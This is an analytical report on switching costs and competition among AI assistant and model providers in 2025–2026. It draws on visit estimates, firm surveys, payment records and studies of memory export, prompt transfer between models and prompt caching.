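Azure's customers probably include more large, established firms. The share of them using more than one model in a given month rose from about a quarter in mid-2023 to nearly half two years later. OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones that Azure sold in that period, so this increase is weak evidence that multihoming spread. A firm that used both GPT-4 and GPT-4o had two models from the same supplier, and the second would have been little help if OpenAI had treated the firm badly.

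Most firms that used several models concentrated more than 90% of their use on one, although a substantial minority gave a second model at least 15%. Demirer and colleagues think the typical firm was experimenting. Some may have been switching from an old model to a new one, since a firm that switched partway through June would count as using two models that month.

Even a small experiment with another supplier's model can improve a firm's outside option, although the firm would still have to move its main workload to switch. The Azure figures could miss some multihoming, because a firm that also bought Claude from Amazon would appear in them as a customer with one model.

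Apps on OpenRouter seem to use a wider range of models. Fradkin found that the programming apps Cline and Roo Code used models from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and others, as did two apps for chatting with invented characters. But an app with thousands of users can show a mixture even if each user always sticks to one model. The makers of such an app have a good outside option, but its users have one only if the app lets them choose the model.

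Payment records come closer to showing overlap between suppliers. Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) uses transactions from more than 50,000 businesses and finds that 50.4% of businesses paid for AI services. It gives OpenAI 35.2% of "paid AI customers" and Anthropic 30.6%. If these are percentages of all businesses, they add up to 65.8%, more than the 50.4% that paid for any AI service, so at least 15.4% of businesses, almost a third of those that paid for AI, must have paid both companies. But if they are percentages of the businesses that paid, which fits the wording better, they add up to less than 100% and there may have been no overlap. Ramp's businesses are also not a random sample of the economy.

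### Two estimates for the same month

Most consumers pay a flat fee or nothing, so their usage can't be measured from token bills. Instead, outside companies estimate how often people open each assistant, and their estimates for September 2026 differ widely.

Infobae, an Argentine news site, reports estimates by the analytics company Similarweb of browser visits to assistants' websites around the world. ChatGPT had 56.4% of them, Gemini 25.0% and Claude 9.6%. DeepSeek had 3.4%, Grok 2.3%, Microsoft's Copilot 1.5% and Perplexity 0.9%. Squaring these shares and adding them up gives

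3,181 + 625 + 92 + 12 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 3,918.

An HHI of about 3,900 corresponds to a market of between two and three companies of equal size. The index was about 5,400 in October 2025, when ChatGPT had 71.8% of visits and Gemini had 13.6%. By this measure, the market became much less concentrated in eleven months.

The other estimate comes from Graphite, which combined website visits with mobile app sessions. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 81% of the total for six assistants, and that no rival reached 10%. ChatGPT contributes 81², or 6,561, to the HHI. The other five shared about 19%, which adds between 72, if they shared it equally, and about 181, if two of them had nearly all of it. The HHI is therefore about 6,700.

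| September 2026 | Browser visits (Similarweb) | Web and app sessions (Graphite) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5.9 billion | 61.35 billion |
| All assistants counted | about 10.5 billion | about 76 billion |
| ChatGPT's share | 56.4% | more than 81% |
| HHI | about 3,900 | about 6,700 |

Graphite also used Similarweb's data, so the gap must come mostly from what each count includes. If both counts define a visit in much the same way, subtracting the browser visits from Graphite's total gives a rough estimate of about 55 billion app sessions for ChatGPT and about 10 billion for the other five assistants combined. ChatGPT would then have had about 85% of the app sessions, compared with 58% of the browser visits to these six assistants.

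ChatGPT's lead is largest on the phone. It had more than nine app sessions for every browser visit, while its rivals together had little more than two. Xataka, a Spanish technology site, points out that a visit can last a few seconds or several hours. Someone who asks ChatGPT three quick questions at different times in an afternoon may add three sessions, while a long morning's work with Claude in a browser may count as a single visit.

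Both estimates leave out some usage. Copilot is built into Windows and Office, so its users seldom need its website. Programmers often use Claude through other tools, and people can run DeepSeek's open models without using DeepSeek's own services. Xataka adds that Similarweb calculates its figures from a panel of users, internet providers and other sources, and that its coverage of China is probably limited.

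### Counting people instead of visits

A third method counts the people who use each app in a month. It gives equal weight to someone who opens ChatGPT once and someone who opens it two hundred times, so it tends to favour assistants that many people use occasionally. Gemini, which benefits from Google's reach, had more than 750 million monthly users by the end of 2025, according to Infobae, citing TechCrunch.

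Shares of monthly users are easy to misread when people use several apps, because each person is counted once for every app they use. Suppose that 100 people all use ChatGPT, 60 of them also use Gemini and 50 also use Claude. The three apps then have 210 users in total, and ChatGPT's share is 48% although all 100 people use it. ChatGPT's share could therefore fall below half without anyone leaving, if people started using other assistants as well.

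A user's outside option depends heavily on whether those 60 Gemini users also use ChatGPT. People who use both have already seen an alternative and have much less left to find out, while people who use only one may not know the other. The estimates from Similarweb and Graphite don't measure this overlap, because they count visits and sessions without showing how many belong to the same person. Measuring it would require following the same people across several apps.

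Session figures can also overstate how locked in people are. A user who opens ChatGPT a hundred times a month and Gemini twice has 98% of her sessions on ChatGPT. But if she uses the two Gemini sessions to check answers that matter to her, she may be better informed than someone who divides her time equally between the two and never compares their answers.

### Losing share without losing users

A provider can lose market share because visits move to rivals or because rivals attract new users. Suppose ChatGPT has 72 of 100 visits. If 15 of those visits move to rivals, ChatGPT loses about a fifth of its visits and its share falls to 57%. Its share also falls to 57% if it keeps all 72 visits but rivals gain 26 from people who had not used an assistant before, because the total rises to 126.

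ChatGPT's experience in 2026 was closer to the second case. Its browser visits rose from about 5.7 billion in January to 5.9 billion in September, while its share fell steeply over the year. Monthly visits to Gemini grew from 1.1 billion in October 2025 to 2.6 billion, and visits to Claude grew from 157 million to about a billion. Anthropic advertised heavily during that period and had a public dispute with the Pentagon. According to Xataka, ChatGPT's share recovered from 53.7% in April to 56.4% in September, while Gemini's slipped from 26.7% to 25.0%.

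Graphite's figures also show that ChatGPT did not shrink. Its sessions were roughly flat from July 2025 to June 2026 and then began to rise. Across the six assistants, sessions grew by 37%, or about 20 billion, in the year to September. The five rivals together had only about 14 billion sessions by the end of that period, so ChatGPT must have gained more than 5 billion.

The businesses in Ramp's records show a similar pattern. In one quarter, Anthropic's share of paying customers rose from 16.7% to 30.6%, while OpenAI's fell from 36.8% to 35.2%. Even if every customer that OpenAI lost on balance had gone to Anthropic, they would explain less than an eighth of Anthropic's gain. The rest of the gain must have come from businesses that were buying AI for the first time, moving from another supplier or adding Anthropic to what they already had.

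This evidence does not prove that few people left ChatGPT. Its user total would also have stayed flat over the year if many people had left and an equal number had joined. Only records of individual accounts could show how many left, and OpenAI, which holds those records, has little reason to publish that number.

The difference matters because competition for new users does little for established users if a provider can treat the two groups differently. A provider that loses established users has to examine how it treated them.

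When users shift some of their use to a rival, the provider may lose no revenue at first. A subscriber who takes half her questions to Claude but keeps her ChatGPT plan still pays OpenAI the full monthly fee until she cancels, and OpenAI spends less on serving her. Her visits to Claude would nonetheless appear in Similarweb's estimates as a gain for Anthropic. A firm that pays by the token and moves half its requests from OpenAI to Claude, however, will see its OpenAI bill fall by about half right away.

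## What users and firms say about using several providers

Surveys can show whether someone who uses Gemini also uses ChatGPT, which visit counts can't. In surveys, most keen users report using two or more assistants, and most large firms report using two or more suppliers. It is much less clear whether they could do without any one of those assistants or suppliers.

### Keen users and their second assistants

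Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed users of AI chat assistants in late 2025 for *Beyond Benchmarks*. They recruited mainly through Reddit forums about AI and productivity, and through professional networks, and received 388 responses. Their figures on using several assistants come from 170 people, of whom 82.4% had used two or more and 52.9% three or more.

A user can try another assistant by opening a browser tab, and Awan and colleagues conclude from this that switching costs are negligible. But the survey didn't measure how hard it is to leave the first assistant, and leaving remains hard for someone whose family history is stored only there. Some people may even keep two assistants because moving everything to one would take too long.

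The 82.4% could also include people who no longer use two assistants. The question covered active use in the past six months, so someone who switched from ChatGPT to Claude in August would still count as a user of both in October.

The sample was unusual too. Nearly 80% of respondents used an assistant daily, and 28% were software developers. Awan and colleagues present their results as a description of engaged users, and they cite two earlier surveys of other groups. One, from January 2025, found that about half of American adults had used a language model and that use of several was common among them. (The paper's text credits this survey to Pew, but its reference list also names the Imagining the Digital Future Center.)

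The other survey, by the research group Rethink Priorities, covered nearly 2,000 American tech workers in early 2025. It reported that 91% had used a language model, 82% ChatGPT, 29% Gemini and 16% Claude. If these are all percentages of the same workers, between 20% and 45% had used at least two of the three assistants, depending on how the groups overlap. That is far below the 82.4% in Awan's survey, even though tech workers should resemble Awan's respondents fairly closely. Gemini's growth during 2025 and the use of other assistants may explain part of the difference, but Awan's recruiting on AI forums probably explains a good deal of it.

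Awan and colleagues also asked users of each assistant whether they had switched to it from a different main assistant.

| Assistant | Users | Switched to it | Switched from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 19 | 8 (42%) | 6 |
| Claude | 45 | 14 (31%) | 11 |
| Gemini | 88 | 21 (24%) | 18 |
| Grok | 26 | 6 (23%) | 5 |
| ChatGPT | 139 | 12 (9%) | – |

The percentages for Gemini and Grok are based on the number of people who rated each assistant. Few people switched to ChatGPT, mainly because most of its users had started there (72% said it was their first assistant). The figure doesn't measure how well ChatGPT keeps its users, and some of those who switched away may still use it as a second assistant.

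People who had started with ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5 on average, while those who had come to it from another assistant rated it 2.82. Awan and colleagues suspect that habit explains the gap. If they are right, habit is a switching cost, and users don't treat assistants as interchangeable. But many people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have already left, in which case the gap suggests that leaving is easy. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish these explanations.

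Some of these users want features that would make leaving harder. Long-term memory across conversations made up 19 of 159 answers about what they most wished their assistant had, second only to image and video generation. Few complained about sycophancy, which made up 5 of 170 answers about the most frustrating limitation, compared with 38 for invented facts. Many users may not have noticed sycophancy.

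### Surveys paid for by investors and sellers

The best-known surveys of firms come from companies with a financial interest in the answers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives at very large companies, whom a contractor chose without random sampling (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026). Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical decision-makers in the summer of 2025 (Menlo Ventures, 2025) and 495 American decision-makers that November (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025). Dataiku, which sells software for managing AI models from different suppliers, commissioned a Harris poll of 600 chief information officers.

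| Survey | Share of spending on models | Use of several suppliers | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | OpenAI about 56% | 81% use or test three or more model families | – |
| Menlo Ventures, summer 2025 | – | – | In a year, 11% changed supplier, 66% upgraded within one and 23% did neither |
| Tully and colleagues | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | – | – |
| Dataiku | – | 81% expect to rely on two or more in 2026 | 55% have switched models at least once |

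In both investors' surveys, the company the investor had backed came first. That doesn't prove bias, because the surveys measured different things. Wang and colleagues left out AI coding start-ups, and coding is where Anthropic is strongest. Tully and colleagues included start-ups and estimated spending from the share of AI work that respondents attributed to each model, not from bills. But a reader who saw only one survey would misjudge how far the two agree.

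The surveys of switching are just as hard to compare. If 11% of firms changed supplier each year and every firm was equally likely to do so, about 30% would have changed at least once in three years, well below Dataiku's 55%. But if moving from one OpenAI model to the next counts as switching, Menlo found that 77% switched in a single year. Dataiku's definition of switching may be broader than the first of these and narrower than the second, or its respondents may differ from Menlo's. Dataiku also reports cost as the main reason for switching, while Menlo says performance matters more than price. The respondents' jobs may explain this difference, since a chief information officer responsible for a budget may well answer differently from an engineer choosing a model.

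Menlo calls switching "relatively easy, but increasingly rare", while Wang and colleagues write that "switching costs are rising". Neither survey reports what switching cost anyone. Wang and colleagues' evidence is that many OpenAI customers still use older models, which they adopted early and which "work well enough". That could be lock-in or a sensible decision to leave working software alone.

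Menlo's later figures show spending moving towards fewer companies. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts firms' yearly spending on using AI at $177 billion, on a web page that also congratulates Anthropic on its stock market listing. A Chinese news article, 岳 (2026), *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, gives more detail from the same report, which draws on a September survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers. Anthropic's share of spending on model APIs rose from 40% to 55% in a year, OpenAI's rose from 27% to 31%, and Google's fell from 21% to 9%, which raised the HHI from about 2,800 to about 4,100. Widespread multihoming is compatible with a concentrated market, because a firm can add suppliers while still spending most of its money with one of them.

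### Three suppliers and no way to leave one

In *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, Costa (2026) combines these surveys with payment records and company announcements, and concludes that firms rarely replace one AI company with another and instead add new ones, because the models are good at different things. A firm might write software with Claude, answer customers with an OpenAI model and analyse long documents with Gemini. If Costa is right about the models, this firm may have no good alternative to any of its three suppliers.

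Adding a second supplier improves a firm's outside option by removing part of the cost of leaving the first, and it helps most when both suppliers do the same work. Suppose a bank runs its customer-service chat on an OpenAI model. Moving the chat to a supplier it has never used would cost $100,000, with $30,000 for the security review and contract and $70,000 for rewriting instructions, reconnecting software and testing answers. If the bank's programmers already use Claude, the bank has already paid the $30,000, and moving the chat to Claude would cost $70,000. If the bank had also been sending one customer question in ten to Claude, it would have done most of the rewriting and testing too, and the move might cost only $20,000.

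Many firms seem to use their second supplier for something smaller or different. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports an August survey on the platforms firms use to build agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. Of 75 firms that used OpenAI's platform, 52 called it their main one, compared with only 17 of the 45 that used Anthropic's. The samples are small, but they show why counting a firm's suppliers is a poor way to measure how much of its work depends on each.

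Some firms prepare to switch providers. Costa describes an internal portal that JPMorgan built for more than 200,000 employees, designed so that the bank could change the models behind it. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, used only OpenAI's models at first, then tested others on legal tasks. Seven models, three of them from other companies, did better than its original system, and Harvey now uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Morgan Stanley instead chose a close partnership with OpenAI. Preparing to switch costs money because a firm has to review each supplier's security and negotiate its terms for handling data. A firm with thirty employees has far fewer people to spread that cost over than JPMorgan does.

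Costa also treats the rarity of switching as evidence that firms see AI companies as complements, but firms that were locked in would also rarely switch. Neither Menlo nor Costa asked the firms that stayed whether they had wanted to leave. The 11% figure comes from Menlo's summer survey, though Costa attributes it to the November one.

### What firms pay for

Payment records don't rely on people to report what they do. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, tracks purchases by its business customers. Its index covers more than 85,000 American businesses and counts any business that pays for AI in a given month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). The index doesn't show how much these businesses use AI or spend on it, as The Decoder points out.

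The monthly index gives the share of all businesses that pay each company, which helps clarify the overlap that Ramp's spring report left unclear. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* gives the overlap for January directly. For April, Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 52% of businesses that used either Anthropic or OpenAI used both. For October, Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI. The shares that paid Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of businesses must have paid both.

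| 2026 | Paid Anthropic | Paid OpenAI | Paid both |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 19.5% | 35.9% | 16% |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% | about 23% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | at least 28.6% |

By October, at least half of the businesses that paid for any AI were therefore paying both companies. The share of all businesses that paid OpenAI but not Anthropic fell from about 20% in January to about 10% in April. These payments are better evidence of multihoming than the surveys, because the businesses spent money on both. But a payment can be very small, and one employee's $20 subscription counts as much as software that handles every invoice.

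Ramp concludes that businesses were mostly adding Anthropic and keeping OpenAI. One of its reasons is that each company lost about 4% of its customers every month, so OpenAI wasn't losing customers unusually fast. This is weak evidence, because the cancellation rates would have been the same even if every customer who left OpenAI had moved to Anthropic. OpenAI had about twice as many customers at the time, and 4% of them was about 1.5% of all businesses, which would have accounted for about half of Anthropic's net gain that month. Stronger evidence is that 79% of Anthropic's customers in January were also paying OpenAI.

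By April, the share of Anthropic's customers that also paid OpenAI had fallen to about 66%. In May, Ramp also reported that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier. Since only about 34% of Anthropic's customers were not paying OpenAI, some of the 43% must have left a different supplier or been counted as switching while still paying OpenAI. Some firms probably left OpenAI, but the published totals don't show how many.

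If 4% of customers cancel every month, about 39% cancel within a year, several times the 11% that changed supplier in Menlo's survey. The two figures describe different kinds of dependence, because Menlo surveyed people who build software on models, while Ramp's cancellations include subscriptions that a few employees were trying out, which a firm can cancel in minutes. Some firms that cancel may also return later or stop using AI altogether.

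Kharazian reports that in Ramp's data, 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn. These businesses, about 850 in all, are largely technology and finance firms backed by venture capital. If they can leave, OpenAI and Anthropic have good reason to treat them well.

### Saying that one would leave

Awan and colleagues asked paying users what they would do if the price of their plan rose by 25%. Of 69 ChatGPT subscribers, 30 said they would keep their plan, 15 would choose a cheaper one, 14 would switch to a competitor and 10 would stop using AI tools. The last answer is hard to believe, because four out of five people in the sample used an assistant every day. Ticking "switch" on a survey is also much easier than explaining a child's allergy to a new assistant and finding out whether it gives good advice.

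Surveys of firms can also overstate how easily they could switch. The executive who tells a pollster that the company could change supplier usually won't have to rewrite the software. She also has a reason to sound ready to leave, because suppliers may offer better terms if they believe her. Dataiku's figure of 81% is a forecast of what chief information officers will do, and firms often postpone plans to use a second supplier.

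A low rate of switching doesn't prove that firms are unwilling to switch, because a firm that can credibly threaten to leave may never need to do so. An OpenAI customer that would have left for Claude may stay because OpenAI releases a better model first. The 66% of Menlo's respondents who upgraded within one supplier could include many such firms, along with others that never looked elsewhere. A better survey would ask firms how long a move would take, what it would cost, and whether they had recently tested a rival on their own work.

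Usage records support some of the surveys' findings and limit what can be concluded from others. Menlo reports that within a month of Claude 4's release, the share of Anthropic's users on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 83% to 16%. OpenRouter's records also show customers moving to newer models from the same company. The surveys correctly describe firms as having several models, but most firms on Azure that used several still put over 90% of their use on one. In the September survey, open models had 19% of American firms' tokens but only 4% of their spending, which is consistent with the price gap on OpenRouter. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* describes firms giving some tasks to cheap Chinese models while continuing to use other models. Many consumers could use a second assistant without adding much to Graphite's session counts.

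## Tests of what can be moved from one assistant to another

If the parent with two years of family matters stored in ChatGPT decided to leave, she might have to wait a week for a copy of her conversations. Some of what she had built up would move easily, some only as a summary, and some not at all.

### Getting the conversations out

OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* describes the first step in moving from ChatGPT to another assistant. A user requests an export from the settings menu, and it can take up to seven days to arrive. The download link expires 24 hours after the user receives it. The file contains the user's chats and other account data, along with a viewer for searching the conversations in a browser. It can't restore deleted chats.

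Staff with Business or Enterprise accounts can't request an export themselves and have to ask the workspace owner. People who merge a personal workspace into a company's may then be unable to open an old download link or request a new file, so it is safer to export the personal workspace first.

The export records a user's conversations well but is a poor substitute for the account. A user loses a good deal even when moving between two personal ChatGPT accounts, according to OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts*. The user uploads the file of old conversations to a new chat, where ChatGPT can refer to it, but the conversations do not reappear as separate chats. Memories, custom instructions, files and GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks) stay in the old account.

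Gemini can do more with the same file. Google launched its import tool on 26 March 2026 (Sanglaji, 2026, *Make the switch*). According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, a user can upload an archive of up to 5 GB from ChatGPT or Claude, which may take a day to process. Her old conversations then appear in Gemini's list of chats, where she can search and continue them. If she uploads a newer archive, Gemini adds the new conversations and overwrites the earlier copies. Someone who also uses ChatGPT or Claude can therefore bring Gemini up to date every few months.

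In April 2026 Google did not offer the tool in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, or to people with work or school accounts. Google was still promoting it in November.

### Carrying over a memory

Users move an assistant's memory differently, by copying and pasting text. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* provides a prompt to paste into the old assistant, with instructions to list every stored memory, in the user's own words where possible. Users then paste the answer into Claude, which extracts the main points and stores them as separate entries they can review. Google's memory import works much the same way.

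This method needs no help from OpenAI, because ChatGPT writes the export in reply to an ordinary request. But for the same reason, the parent can't be sure that the list is complete. Anthropic's prompt includes a request to confirm that nothing is missing, but ChatGPT could get that wrong. Shanklin recommends ChatGPT's Thinking mode because it writes a more thorough summary, so the contents of the export depend partly on which setting the user chooses.

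Anthropic describes importing memory into Claude as experimental and says that it may not always succeed. It designed Claude's memory mainly for work, and warns that Claude may not keep imported personal details unrelated to work. A freelance designer moving notes about her clients may hardly notice this limit, but a parent should check whether Claude has kept her child's allergy, and add it by hand if not.

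| What the user has in ChatGPT | Upload to another ChatGPT account | Import to Gemini | Memory import to Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past conversations | A file to refer to in one chat | Separate chats that she can continue | Only what the summary includes |
| Memories | Stay behind | A written summary | A written summary, with a preference for work topics |
| Custom assistants | Stay behind | No import step | No import step |

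Neither Google's nor Anthropic's instructions include a step for moving projects or connected accounts, such as email and calendars, so the user has to set these up again. The habits she has developed aren't stored in any file. For example, she may know that ChatGPT gives better answers about school letters when she pastes in the previous letter, but she will have to find out what works with Claude.

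A careful user also has to decide what not to move, because Google can use imported chats to train its models. Tech and Social Cohesion point out that users can't easily choose which conversations to bring. They describe Selective Memory, a tool from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group. It flags conversations in an archive that may be sensitive, such as those about health or money, so the user can remove or edit them before uploading the rest. But the user has to install the programming language Python and review the conversations one by one. With two years of chats, that could take much longer than the rest of the move.

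In all these cases the user moves the data herself. Android Authority's *Gemini launches memory and chat import feature* describes the same manual steps. Direct transfers between companies are mostly still "a work in progress", although European law provides for them, according to *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) by DTI, an organisation that works on moving personal data between services. DTI doubts that technical difficulty is the reason. It has also written a common format for exported conversations, described in its *AI & Data Portability*. This format would help a new assistant read old chats, but it can't ensure that the assistant uses them in the same way. DTI's *future of AI portability* (2025) notes that different models may draw different inferences from the same data and behave differently as a result.

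### How much a summary can lose

Anthropic doesn't say how often its memory import fails. A tester could measure the loss by asking the old and new assistants the same fifty personal questions and counting how many of each assistant's answers took account of what the user had said in the past. Information can be lost both when the old assistant exports it and when the new one imports it. If ChatGPT lists 90% of what it has stored and Claude keeps 80% of that list, 72% arrives. The missing 28% could be trivial or could include something important, such as an allergy.

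In *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested what summaries can leave out by asking a model questions about 100 legal contracts and changing parts of the text. When they replaced the passage containing the answer with a summary of the same length, the quality score fell by 0.211. Replacing it with irrelevant text lowered the score by 0.222, so the summary helped very little. When they kept that passage and compressed the rest, the score hardly changed, going from 0.497 to between 0.484 and 0.497.

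A summary therefore causes problems only when someone asks about a detail it left out. Personal memories probably lose less than contracts do when summarized, because exact wording matters far more in a contract than in a preference for short answers. But ChatGPT has to write its summary before anyone knows what the parent will ask Claude next year.

Any model can read a written memory, but some systems instead store what they have learned about a user as a "soft prompt", a set of numbers trained to work with one model. Zhao, Gao and colleagues explain in *Don't Start Over* that soft prompts become obsolete when the provider upgrades the model, and normally require expensive retraining. They propose a small program that converts old soft prompts for the new model. If consumer assistants came to rely on soft prompts, a user who asked for everything in writing would get only part of what the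 assistant had learned about her.

### What a firm has to redo

A firm that uses an API to read its invoices, for example, may have to do much more than change the model's name in its software when it switches models. The amount of extra work depends on how much it has built around the old model.

| Part of the system | What the firm can keep | What it has to do again |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, the written instructions sent with each invoice | The text | Adjust them to the new model |
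| Tests | Old invoices and the correct answers | Run them all and examine the new errors |
| Tool calls, the model's requests to use the firm's other software | The software itself | Describe it in the new provider's format and check that the model uses it correctly |
| Fine-tuned model, one given extra training on the firm's examples | The examples | Usually, pay to train another model |
| Files stored with the provider | The originals | Upload them and make them searchable |
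| Safety review | The firm's rules and earlier findings | Look for new kinds of failure and check how the provider handles data |

Some of the work of adapting prompts to a new model is easy to automate. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* describes a system that rewrites them. Instructions about meaning, such as what counts as a late invoice, transferred reliably. Instructions that enforce an exact output format or follow one provider's conventions needed more work. The system reduced manual revision by 97%, and its prompts did as well as those written by experts.

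But the researchers had 128,000 examples with known answers to test against. A firm that has never recorded the right answers can't use software to tune its prompts in this way, and can't tell whether its old prompts still work. A good collection of test cases may therefore improve a firm's outside option more than a good prompt does, because the test cases remain useful with every model the firm considers.

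### Prompts tuned for another model

The text of a prompt is easy to copy, but a prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, call this "model drifting" and describe it as common and severe. Their method finds good prompts for both models on a few sample tasks, learns how the two sets differ, and applies the same changes to a firm's other prompts.

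The size of the loss varies widely between experiments. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports one of the broadest comparisons, with eleven models and a test of whether a statement follows from a passage of text. The researchers tuned a prompt to correct each model's mistakes, then gave it to the other models. On average, accuracy was 1.4% lower than with the receiving model's original prompt, so a firm switching models would have done slightly better to discard its tuned prompt.

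The comparison with a plain prompt also leaves out what the firm could gain by tuning a new prompt. Suppose a new model answers 80% of questions correctly with a plain prompt, 86% with one tuned for it, and 79% with the firm's old prompt. If the firm copies the old prompt, its accuracy is seven percentage points lower than it could be, but only until it tunes a new one. This part of the switching cost is mostly a one-off expense for staff time and computing.

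In other experiments, more of a prompt's benefit carried over to a new model. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) tested prompts that make a model's creative answers more varied. On one small model, prompts developed for two other models produced 64–67% of the gain in diversity and 79–83% of the gain in novelty that its own prompts did. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned for a DeepSeek model usually also helped Llama and GPT-4.1, though generally by less, and occasionally did worse than the original prompts.

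A prompt tuned for one model can also help a stronger one. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 14.49% of chess puzzles with its usual prompt and 17.59% with one tuned for a weaker model. Whether a prompt tuned for one model helped another depended on the pair of models. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened the examples in prompts as far as possible and found that most of the shortened prompts still worked on other models, but one made for a Qwen model failed on all five other models.

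These results are easier to reconcile if a prompt contains two kinds of instruction. Advice about the task, such as how to approach a chess puzzle, can help any model that doesn't already follow it. Corrections for one model's recurring errors are of little use to a model that makes different errors, and may worsen its performance. A firm that has added a line to its prompt every time something went wrong probably has many such corrections.

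Users can't predict which prompt will suit a new model from how well each one worked on the old one. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites a study in which Cao and colleagues ranked prompts by performance on several models. Agreement between the rankings was only 0.238, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The paper also cites Voronov and colleagues, who found that the best prompt formats don't carry over even between models of the same family.

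A firm that stays with its provider may also have to redo its prompts whenever the provider withdraws a model. The cost of switching is then only the amount by which moving to a rival exceeds the cost of staying. Playtech's imaginary company had to spend €32,000 to save €2,000 a month. If its current supplier withdrew the old model and adapting to the replacement cost €10,000, moving to the rival would cost only €22,000 more than staying, which the company would recover in eleven months. A finance director who looked only one year ahead would now switch. A provider that frequently retires models may therefore reduce its customers' lock-in.

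### The cost of sending a long history again

A model doesn't retain earlier messages in a conversation. The firm's software, or the assistant app, sends them again with every new question, so in a long conversation the model has to process a lot of text each time. To reduce this work, providers keep a prompt cache, which stores the results of processing the beginning of a prompt. If the next prompt begins with exactly the same text, the provider reuses those results and charges less. A cache is called warm if it already holds the text and cold if it doesn't.

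A new provider's cache is always cold. Lu and colleagues measured the cost of this by sending the same histories to DeepSeek, as the old provider, and Qwen, as the new one. They put a unique marker in every sentence so that the first request would find nothing in either cache, then repeated requests to measure the price with a warm cache.

| Length of history | First request to Qwen, compared with continuing at DeepSeek with a warm cache | First request to Qwen, compared with sending everything to DeepSeek with a cold cache |
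|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 1,225% more | 46.8% less |
| 100,000 tokens | 2,412% more | 44.3% less |
| 200,000 tokens | 2,529% more | 44.2% less |

The first comparison applies to a customer who leaves in the middle of a conversation. She gives up DeepSeek's warm cache and pays 13 to 26 times as much for her next request. The second applies if DeepSeek has already cleared its cache, for example because she hasn't used the conversation for a while. She would then pay the full price at either provider, and Qwen's was lower, even though Qwen divided the same text into about 1.4 times as many tokens.

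The sums are small, even though the percentages are large. At the prices in the study, the next request in a 100,000-token conversation costs roughly 0.06 US cents at DeepSeek with a warm cache and 1.6 cents at Qwen with a cold one. A company that moved a million such conversations at once would pay about $15,000 extra. It could avoid most of that by finishing old conversations with DeepSeek and starting new ones with Qwen. With a more expensive model, at $5 per million tokens, the first request after the move would cost 50 cents.

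Once Qwen's cache is warm, a request costs about 0.2 cents, or about three times as much as at DeepSeek. The customer would face this price difference even if moving were free. With 200,000 tokens, Qwen was also much slower, taking 70.6 seconds to begin its first answer and 41.4 seconds with a warm cache, compared with 1.5 seconds at DeepSeek. The study covered only these two providers, so another pair could give quite different results.

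The discount for a warm cache reflects a real saving. When Lu and colleagues ran a small model on a laptop's graphics card, a warm cache cut the cost of processing about 65,000 tokens by a factor of 237, and the time from 48.1 seconds to 0.21. Economic models predict that providers will invest in making it costly to leave, but this switching cost could arise without any such intention.

Lu and colleagues propose that a new provider charge less for the older parts of a transferred history. They calculate that this would reduce the first charge by 4.4% to 67.6%, depending on how steeply the discount grew with age. No provider offers such a scheme. The new provider would need a way to verify how old each part was, and it would give up income from people who had already decided to join it.

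### Agents and the connections they need

An agent needs access to other services, such as a calendar, a payment system or a store of documents. If five assistants each needed a separate link to each of twenty services, developers would need to build 100 links. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic developed and anyone can use for free, gives assistants and services a common way to connect. Each assistant and each service then needs only one adapter, so developers would build 25 in all.

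Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) argue in *Protocols and Power* that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes models more interchangeable. A firm that has connected its invoice system through MCP can use the same connection with another provider's model. By August 2025 there were well over 5,000 MCP adapters for outside services, and OpenAI and Google had said they would support the protocol.

MCP can transfer only what each company chooses to make available. Moure and colleagues note that Slack, Reddit and Facebook restrict outside access to their data, and that companies that make assistants can also withhold conversation histories and memories. By 2025, developers had built adapters for storing memories but had not agreed on a standard for what the memories should contain or how to protect them. A user could therefore connect a new assistant to her calendar through MCP but still have to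 tell it about her family again.

Easy switching between models can also leave users dependent on the app that offers the choice. Moure and colleagues describe how the programming app Cursor and the search app Perplexity let people choose among several companies' models. These apps also gather information about the user's projects and preferences. A programmer who dislikes a new version of Claude can select another model in Cursor within seconds, but switching models doesn't help if she dislikes what Cursor does with her data.

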